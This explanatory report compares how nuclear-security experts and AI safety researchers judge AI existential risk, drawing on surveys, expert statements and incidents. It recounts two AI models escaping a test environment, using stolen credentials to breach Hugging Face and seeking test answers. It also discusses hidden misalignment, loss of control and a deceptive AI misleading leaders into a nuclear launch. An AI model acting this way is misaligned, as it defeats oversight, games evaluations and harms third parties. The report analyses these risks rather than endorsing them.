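# Do nuclear-security and arms-control experts take AI existential risk as seriously as AI safety researchers?

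## Who are the two groups, and what would taking the risk equally seriously mean?

Nuclear-security and arms-control experts work to prevent the use, spread and theft of nuclear weapons. AI safety researchers work to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend, and many of them believe AI could end human life. It matters whether the nuclear experts agree, because people who want to restrain AI often propose borrowing treaties, inspections and deterrence from the nuclear field.

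An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is one of mass death short of extinction; the organisers of one forecasting tournament set the threshold at 10% of humanity dying within five years. A nuclear war or an AI disaster could be catastrophic without being existential, so an expert may fear a catastrophic outcome but not an existential one.

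### The nuclear field

Deterrence analysts study how the threat of retaliation keeps states from attacking one another. Arms-control advocates press governments for agreements that limit weapons. Nonproliferation specialists try to keep nuclear weapons, and the materials for them, from reaching more states or terrorist groups. Officials, civilian and military, run the forces and negotiate the treaties. Much of the field's public argument comes from organisations outside government, among them these seven:

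- The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in its *2025 Annual Report*, traces its origin to scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, who founded it in 1945. The magazine now covers nuclear risk, climate change, biosecurity and AI, and its Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock.
- The Arms Control Association, a US membership organisation dating from 1971, promotes arms-control policies and publishes the journal *Arms Control Today*.
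- SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has since 1966 supplied data and analysis on conflict, armaments and disarmament.
- The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Policy* programme, part of a Washington think tank, employs analysts of deterrence, arms control, nonproliferation and nuclear energy.
- The media owner Ted Turner, the former senator Sam Nunn and the former energy official Charles Curtis launched the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2001 to reduce nuclear, biological and chemical threats, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI at 20* (2021) recalls.
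- The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in California, trains nonproliferation specialists and does research on weapons of mass destruction.
- The European Leadership Network, in *Our Network Structure*, describes a membership of senior former ministers, officials and security experts, with a younger group beside them.

People move between these lines of work. Former senior military figures helped to found the Arms Control Association, according to its *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*, and a number of the James Martin Center's experts once held senior government posts, according to Middlebury's *2024-2026 Experiential Learning and Research Impact Report Released*. So an advocate of disarmament may once have helped to run a deterrent. The seven organisations are a reasonable guide to the field's analysts and advocates, but a poorer one to serving officials and the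 officers who operate nuclear forces, who presumably have less freedom to publish what they think.

AI is already on these agendas. The Bulletin devoted its November 2025 annual fundraising event to discussing AI as an existential risk. The James Martin Center held a conference on AI in the nuclear and biological domains in April 2026 and then issued principles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile on Idealist, a non-profit jobs site, now lists "emerging technology threats" beside nuclear and biological ones. These examples don't show whether the experts involved have the same danger in mind as AI safety researchers.

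### Three dangers that go by the name of AI risk

AI could help cause a nuclear war. The main concern is its use in nuclear command and control (NC3), the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Suppose software reading satellite data reports missiles that do not exist. An officer with minutes to decide may accept the report because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment.

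AI could also do damage from outside the command system. Nuclear analysts call the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems entanglement, and it can make an attack on one look like an attack on the other. If an AI-run cyberattack disabled a satellite that served both kinds of force, the victim might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike. Analysts call it strategic stability when nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race to build more weapons. An AI that could reliably locate a rival's missile submarines would weaken that stability by giving the rival a reason to build more weapons or fire sooner.

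A different danger is that an AI system does what its user wants, and the user wants help making weapons of mass destruction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives biological weapons as the leading case in its survey of what AI researchers fear, because AI could sharply lower the skill needed to design them.

Another risk is loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It stems from misalignment, when a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that stay hidden until the system has more power. AI safety researchers worry most about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that builds its more capable successors. If each generation builds the next faster than people can check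 the work, a hidden fault could worsen until no one can fix it.

A small, reversible case occurred in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to breach the company Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to a test OpenAI was using to evaluate them. Hugging Face contained the intrusion. AI safety researchers fear a similar episode with a system that nobody can contain.

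These dangers can overlap, since a system that had escaped control might start a war or release a pathogen. But they call for different remedies. A rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch addresses faulty warnings but not superintelligence. So a nuclear expert can be deeply alarmed about what AI might do to an early-warning system while giving almost no thought to loss of control.

### What AI safety researchers believe

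In 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Much of the present question comes from that comparison, though the signatories gave no probability and proposed no measures.

Individuals at the AI company Anthropic have since been more specific. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10% and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His estimate concerns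 future systems. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that concern rises with seniority, according to Fortune (2026).

Hubinger's estimate is not unusual in his profession. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction and told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave no figure but expects humans to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment. Computer scientists' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe range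 from near zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy).

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to find out why people with similar training differ so much on AI risk ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of those who replied were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers. Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that those risks are "generally overstated", so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, and a nuclear expert might well hold both.

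On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the claim that people overstate the risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. But only seven safety researchers seem to have answered, since all of their averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of these respondents came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others saw future AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. A nuclear expert who holds the tool view can take fully seriously the danger that AI will mislead a commander or help a terrorist. But loss of control, at least in the form AI safety researchers fear, makes sense only to someone who accepts the agent view.

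Field suspects that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. About 63% of his respondents knew nothing about instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less inclined to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also had his respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. So explaining the theory to nuclear experts might not change their minds.

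AI researchers in general are a different group from AI safety researchers, and they worry less about existential risk. In a survey described in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of AI researchers named an existential threat from out-of-control AI as their biggest worry, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. As Tech Brew (2025) pointed out, these answers date from the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived.

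The broadest recent statement from inside the industry is "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. More than 1,300 developers and executives had signed the statement when Clarke (2026) wrote about it in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, an article in the Arms Control Association's journal.

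It is unclear how much agreement lies behind those signatures. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn staff numbers to estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Many of the rest may never have seen the text. The wording also let people sign for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and said that survival requires a coordinated slowdown, whereas a colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote of "possible tail-risks" and was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole text too soft. In his view, experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and engineers would close a bridge with either chance of collapse.

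### Three tests of seriousness

The obvious test is how likely each group thinks an AI existential catastrophe is. Estimates are comparable only if they cover the same outcome over the same period. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years. Amodei's, from 2025, is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which might include outcomes that people survive. A risk of 10% per decade that held steady until 2100 would add up to about 54%, because the chance of surviving 7.4 such decades is 0.9 to the power 7.4, or 46%. Hubinger makes no such projection, but a nuclear expert who answered "10% by 2100" would be a good deal less worried than he is, despite giving the same number.

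How seriously a group takes AI risk can also be judged by where it ranks AI among other dangers, but a low rank doesn't necessarily mean a low probability. Field cites an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of published AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. Together with the 3% who named existential risk as their chief worry, that figure suggests that many researchers assign the risk a substantial probability but worry more about something else, although the two samples differ. Rank needs particular care with nuclear experts. Because they have spent their careers on nuclear dangers, one of them could rank AI second while thinking it as likely to cause extinction as Hinton does.

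Finally, the action people demand ranges from more research, through the preparations that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want, to outright prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Any international limit would also need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply.

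Action is the easiest test to observe but the hardest to interpret. At a Vatican assembly in July 2026, Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and AI developers issued the Rome Declaration, which calls for measures to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement unless there are means to monitor and halt it. They gave no probability for the risk, and someone who put it at 1% could endorse that demand as readily as someone who put it at 50%. Arms-control experts may also propose a treaty sooner than others would, because negotiating restraint is their profession.

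Amodei shows that a person can pass one test and fail another. His 25% estimate, even allowing for its loose wording, puts him among the more worried people in his industry. But he runs a company that builds frontier AI, and the statement he signed does not ask any company to slow down, so he fails the action test by the standard of those who want a prohibition. He may still be sincere. Experts who spoke to Nolan argue that a company that slowed down alone would only let less cautious rivals get ahead, and a person who believes that can think the danger is very large and keep building.

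## What do nuclear organisations say is the main danger from AI?

Nuclear organisations' main worry about AI is that it will lead people into a nuclear war by mistake. In the usual scenario, a human still gives the order, but relies on information that software has distorted and has little time to check it. These organisations say less about machines that launch weapons by themselves, and very little about AI that escapes human control.

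### How AI could mislead people in a nuclear alert

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) describes nuclear use as the end of a long process that runs through many connected systems, not the single decision by a head of state that people often picture. He notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and control. If a state's policy is launch on warning, meaning it fires before the enemy's warheads land, the whole process may take only minutes.

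AI can sort through data from early-warning satellites and radars faster than people can, which might give leaders more time to think, but it can also report an attack that isn't happening. In September 1983 a partly automated Soviet system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on. Su, Wan and colleagues cite the case in a 2025 report for SIPRI, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. They add that there have been very few nuclear crises from which an AI system could learn, and that an attacker could tamper with the training data.

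Officers then have to judge whether the warning is real. A machine-learning system may give no intelligible reason for its conclusion, so an officer who doubts it has little basis for challenging it. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) fear that automation bias would lead the next person in Petrov's position to trust the machine.

If the warning holds up, the leader has to choose a response. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions. Even an accurate menu would push a leader towards war if it offered three kinds of strike but didn't suggest telephoning the other side.

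Leaders may also have less time to decide. Singer (2026) writes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that they have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. He thinks hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, could cut that to less than ten. Under stress, people tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days, and the president's advisers had time to discard them.

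Shanahan regards automating the last step, the launch order, as a well-understood risk that governments could forbid fairly easily. He is more troubled by AI outside the nuclear system. For example, an intelligence analyst might draft an assessment with a chatbot, and another office might build on it. By the time the conclusion reaches the president's advisers, none of them may know that a language model was involved. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that feed into nuclear options.

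Something close to his scenario happened within a year. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes an intelligence report that went round the US military during the war with Iran in the spring of 2026. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce it, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026). *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials discovered the error shortly before the operation.

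Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That is a stretch, because the interception would have had to start a war, the war would have had to turn nuclear, and even then some people would probably have survived. But a false document did bring two nuclear powers closer to a clash, even though there was no AI inside nuclear command and control.

Analysts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into it. A year later Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "directly". Shanahan quotes the general in charge of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, as telling the Senate that the command will use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making"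 under human authority. Analysts could differ on whether such a tool is part of nuclear command or an aid to it.

### AI and attacks on nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after an attack, known as second-strike capability. States protect it largely by hiding weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. Su and colleagues cite Chinese researchers who say that China and Russia increasingly fear what American technology for tracking mobile launchers could do once it matures. Americans have a similar worry about their submarines. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for missiles on road vehicles as a backup.

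A state that doubts its hidden forces will survive an attack may adopt launch on warning. False alarms then become far more dangerous, because leaders must act on a sensor report before anything has exploded. So AI that improves one country's surveillance could make a false alarm in another country more likely to start a war, even if the warning system there contains no AI.

Conventional attacks raise a related problem. Acton (2018), of the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten satellites and other command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. His argument does not depend on AI, but AI could make it more pressing by making conventional weapons better at finding and reaching such targets. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, makes the entanglement of AI-enabled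 conventional systems with nuclear risks one of its three main categories, alongside nuclear command and the nuclear balance. Su and colleagues divide the subject in almost the same way.

Their clearest example comes from the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which had AI-based guidance and target recognition, and one hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near the centres from which Pakistan commands its nuclear forces. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The incident shows how dangerous entanglement can be, but it is weaker evidence about AI. The missile was alarming because of its speed and target, and Pakistan would have faced much the same question if the missile had used older guidance. AI might matter more next time, since a government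 with 30 seconds to decide has a strong reason to automate its assessment.

Su and colleagues draw on several European Leadership Network studies of how nuclear powers think about these problems. The studies cover AI in warning, targeting and decision support, and the risk that hackers could corrupt military AI. The study on Russia is part of their evidence that Russian experts broadly want people to stay in charge of nuclear use. The study on China is relevant to the fear that a state with a smaller or less advanced arsenal might strike first because it doubts its forces would survive.

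### Where weapon-making and loss of control come in

In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board, an influential group of experts, moved the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The main statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), is mostly about nuclear arms, climate change and biological threats, with a little over a paragraph on AI. The board worries about AI in the armed forces, errors by language models, disinformation and AI-designed pathogens. It asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command and control.

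A companion text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), covers AI in more detail. It adds that relying heavily on opaque systems could be a serious danger even if a human always makes the final decision. Neither text discusses loss of control.

The board counts "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among "apocalyptic dangers", which it calls existential risks in the next sentence, but it never explains how AI could become one by itself. By contrast, it devotes a paragraph to mirror life, meaning laboratory-made cells whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones. No one has built such a cell, yet the board warns that one could multiply beyond control and kill people, animals and plants, and it urges governments to prevent its creation. The board was therefore willing to warn about a technology that doesn't exist yet and could escape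 its makers, but it did not describe AI that way in January 2026. Six months later, *AI for peace*, by the Bulletin's own journalists Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), covered the assembly behind the Rome Declaration, which does address self-improving AI.

Kimball goes further than the board. His September 2026 editorial repeats the central warning of "Pacing the Frontier". He calls "disarming AI" and preventing nuclear war two existential challenges that governments can no longer treat separately, and he expects self-improving AI to raise the risk of catastrophe. His proposals are narrower than his warning, because they would not require AI companies to stop automating their own research. They include a commitment to human control over nuclear use, automated "firebreaks" in command systems, less reliance on prompt retaliation, and independent audits of AI in nuclear operations.

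Shanahan's thinking comes closest to that of AI safety researchers, although he doesn't use their vocabulary. He warns that AI agents, which can act without human direction and learn over time, may become hard to predict or control. He also observes that it's much harder to enforce limits on what an agent must not do than to give it a task, a problem AI safety researchers have worked on for years. But his concern is what such an agent might do to nuclear operations, and he doesn't discuss an agent that threatens humanity by other means.

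The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has asked a wider group. For NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study team interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technological innovation. From their answers the team drew three risks:

- new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces, particularly through AI-assisted attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security
- new routes to nuclear escalation
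- a higher risk of nuclear proliferation and terrorism

The team also identified three opportunities: more reliable warning, stronger deterrence with less pressure to race, and new forms of cooperation. Loss of control is not on the list of risks. But the team asked about nuclear security, so the experts may have had views on AI that they had no reason to mention. NTI stresses that the findings do not represent a consensus.

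Many supporters of deterrence hope that AI might help. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate.

Nonproliferation specialists also have reason to care about AI because it could help people make weapons. NTI now publishes regular reviews of AI in biology. Last winter, it warned that capabilities were outpacing safety measures and that the next 18 months would probably be pivotal. Its spring 2026 review described steadier progress but noted that AI coding agents were making computational biology accessible to more people. The James Martin Center also paired nuclear and biological risks at its April 2026 conference. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a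 single nuclear explosion, so this work addresses catastrophic risk. In most of these scenarios, though, the danger comes from a person using AI.

### The case for putting human error first

Slovic and Lin (2026) make the best argument for the nuclear field's priorities in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. The article, written for the Bulletin shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, begins with his warning. Slovic and Lin point out that superintelligence does not exist yet, whereas today's AI already shapes what leaders see in a crisis. They argue that it could contribute to a nuclear war without launching or recommending anything, because the people who receive its output have weaknesses.

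One of these is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, researchers described a winnable ground war with Iran and offered a nuclear strike on a city as a quicker way to end it. Among participants who read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the war. Among those who read that it would kill 2 million, 27.6% preferred it, only four percentage points fewer.

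The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. This bears on Kimball's worry about menus, because an AI system could make nuclear use more attractive just by adding a worse option to the list, even if every casualty figure were correct. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate AI would not be enough to protect leaders from bad decisions.

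The experiment is limited as evidence about AI because it involved no AI, and members of the public answering a survey have neither the pressures nor the advice that a president would have. Even so, a human in the loop is a weak safeguard if the human reasons badly about mass death.

Someone who fears loss of control could accept all of this and still reply that it does not address the danger from AI itself. A system that had escaped control would not need launch authority. It might mislead leaders into launching the weapons themselves, which would exploit the weakness that Slovic and Lin describe. Their argument gives safety researchers another reason to worry about a deceptive and highly capable AI.

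The timing argument is stronger. If AI can already help to start a nuclear war, governments have good reason to deal with that now, whatever they believe about superintelligence. But this shows only that the nuclear danger is more immediate, not that it is larger, and Slovic and Lin don't estimate either risk.

### Would any state let a machine launch?

Singer thinks researchers have spent too much effort on the risk of machines firing nuclear weapons, because no government will hand over that decision. He cites a King's College London study in which language models, playing leaders in simulated crises, resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. He argues that no leader would put a language model in that position. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, faults such a simulation because its random accidents could only make a crisis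 worse and began only once play had reached the nuclear level.

Singer gives several reasons. An enemy could manipulate the system's inputs, and there has never been a two-sided nuclear war from which it could learn. US law calls for a human in the loop, and China and the United States agreed on the same principle in 2024. Above all, politicians trust their own judgment and guard their power, authoritarian rulers most of all. Singer also cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because China is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects in public tenders.

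During the Cold War, the Soviet Union deployed a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker. A human still made the final choice, so Dead Hand does not refute Singer outright, but it weakens his argument from vanity. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war gives up very little by arranging for someone, or something, to retaliate afterwards.

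Schwartz and Horowitz identify a different motive, which is to make nuclear threats more convincing. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Handing the decision to a computer might make the threat more believable, because the leader could no longer back down. The usual comparison is with a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws out the steering wheel.

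To test the idea, Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that in 2030 Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. The warning does not mention nuclear weapons at first, but participants then read a version in which Vladimir Putin explicitly threatens a nuclear strike. In one variant he keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack. Each member of the public saw one variant, and the members of parliament (MPs) saw both in random order. For the second public survey, the researchers removed a sentence stressing that a computer would have the final say, which made it a harder test.

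| Sample | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use, automated compared with human-controlled | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, against 10.9% for the human-controlled one |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
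| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 0.6 points higher, not significant | Lower: support for defying it fell by about 9 points |

The MPs matter most here because they are closest to the people a real threat would target. They were more willing to give way to an automated threat than to a human-controlled one, which is puzzling because they thought a strike about equally likely in either case. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the attacker, or that they thought an automated threat would be an easier excuse for backing down.

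Automation also added less than making the nuclear threat explicit did. On a seven-point scale of willingness to back down, MPs moved 0.39 points when the threat became explicitly nuclear and 0.56 points when it was both explicit and automated. A leader could therefore get about 70% of the effect by making an explicit threat and keeping control of the weapons.

The design of the experiments also favoured automation, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemies that its system was on without revealing how it worked, and would be tempted to bluff.

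The surveys measured how the targets of a threat would react, not what the leader making it would do, so they do not show that any state will automate a launch. The same researchers, Schwartz and Horowitz, concede in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that most leaders are unlikely to do so. They think the temptation is greatest for a government that fears an attack on its leadership or is losing a conventional war. Singer is therefore probably right about most governments in most circumstances, but his claim that none would ever do it is too strong.

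## How likely do security experts think it is that humans will lose control of AI?

In 2026, the median estimate among 111 US national-security professionals was a 33% chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years. Yet most of them put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%. There seem to be no published estimates from nuclear specialists alone, so the best evidence comes from mixed groups that include some of them.

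### A survey of US security professionals

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The team sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the 111 people who completed the survey, 87% serve or have served in the US government, some as under secretaries or generals. But 85% also said their job involves work on the risks and opportunities of AI, and the team warns that the sample probably overrepresents people who regard AI as an important policy issue.

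It isn't clear how many respondents were nuclear specialists. The questionnaire put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into a single category, and 15% of respondents, at most 17 people, chose it as an area of expertise. Some nuclear experts may have chosen defence or diplomacy instead. Forty-two respondents, most of them experts in defence or in weapons of mass destruction, took an optional section on nuclear weapons. Everyone received the questions about loss of control, but the paper does not break down those answers by specialty.

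Respondents generally expect AI to advance quickly. Their median guess for when AI would reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields was 2032, and 80% expected this by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people thought it would never arrive. So when respondents give low estimates of extinction risk, it is probably not because they think powerful AI is far away.

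Their estimates of loss of control are harder to interpret. The middle half ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. The question is only paraphrased, as the probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), adds that there would be no way to regain control. This matters because an AI agent that breaks out of a test and is caught the next day has operated outside human control, but humans have regained it. An estimate of 33% is very high if respondents meant a permanent loss of control, but not alarming, and perhaps even low, if they had such incidents in mind.

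The answers on deaths suggest that most respondents did not have human extinction in mind. Although 26% of them put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher, the most common answers were between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of extinction within the next 50 years below 1%. Someone who gave the typical answers, 33% for loss of control and under 1% for extinction, must think humanity would survive a loss of control at least 97% of the time. Few of the AI safety researchers who fear superintelligence would agree. Many of them would also count a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived.

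In the survey, 61% put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. This figure covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Of those, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 34 people at or above their limit are less than a third of the full sample. According to a heading in the report's appendix, most experts place the risk above their limit, but only 45% of the 56 did so.

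A person can also be in the 61% without thinking the risk is large. The largest group of respondents, 35%, said that society should accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe for the benefits of leading in AI. Anyone in that group who put the risk at 2% would consider it too high. The result shows that many security professionals think the world is taking an unreasonable risk, but it isn't evidence that they think catastrophe is as likely as Evan Hubinger does.

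The survey's promoters have sometimes overstated its results. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33%, so at least half of the respondents thought this less likely than not. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and respondents might well give higher figures now.

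Respondents also worried more about other threats than about loss of control. When they ranked the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. The threat closest to loss of control, humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, made the top three for 39%. Among the 42 who answered the nuclear section, the leading worries were faulty AI-assisted warnings or recommendations and automation bias, each in the top three for 62%. In their written comments, they most feared accidental nuclear use. Nuclear organisations publish the same worries, which makes it more plausible that those organisations reflect what people in the field think.

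### What earlier forecasts add

The Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the survey's authors came from, had tried to measure expert opinion four years earlier. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting Existential Risks*). The tournament included 80 experts on different dangers and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued about them in teams and revised them.

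| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US security professionals, 2026 | AI outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
| US security professionals, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave 10% or more |
| US security professionals, 2026 | Extinction from AI within 50 years | Most gave less than 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 12% |
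| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

The table's two definitions of catastrophe differ greatly in scale. Ten million people are about 0.1% of humanity, so the tournament's threshold is roughly 80 times higher. If a security professional and an AI expert both answered "10%", they would be assigning the same probability to events of very different sizes.

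Only 12 of the tournament's 80 experts were nuclear specialists. For AI questions, the organisers grouped them with specialists in fields such as biosecurity and climate change as "non-domain experts". The group's median is at best a rough guide to what the nuclear specialists thought, because their estimates could all have been well above or below it. Even a separate figure for the nuclear specialists would be limited by the small sample.

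The nuclear specialists' median forecast for human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, less than a fifth of what AI experts gave for extinction from AI. The specialists think some people would almost certainly survive a nuclear war. If they apply the same standard to AI, they will want to know how it could kill everyone, and a scenario that ends in a nuclear exchange won't convince them.

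The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruists have worried about extinction from AI for years, so the experts' medians may be higher than the medians for their fields as a whole.

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term predictions and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. That is some reason to discount the superforecasters' low risk estimates, since people who expect slow progress would naturally expect less danger. But the people who predicted the near future well were not consistently more or less worried about extinction, so the scores do not show which group is right about the risk.

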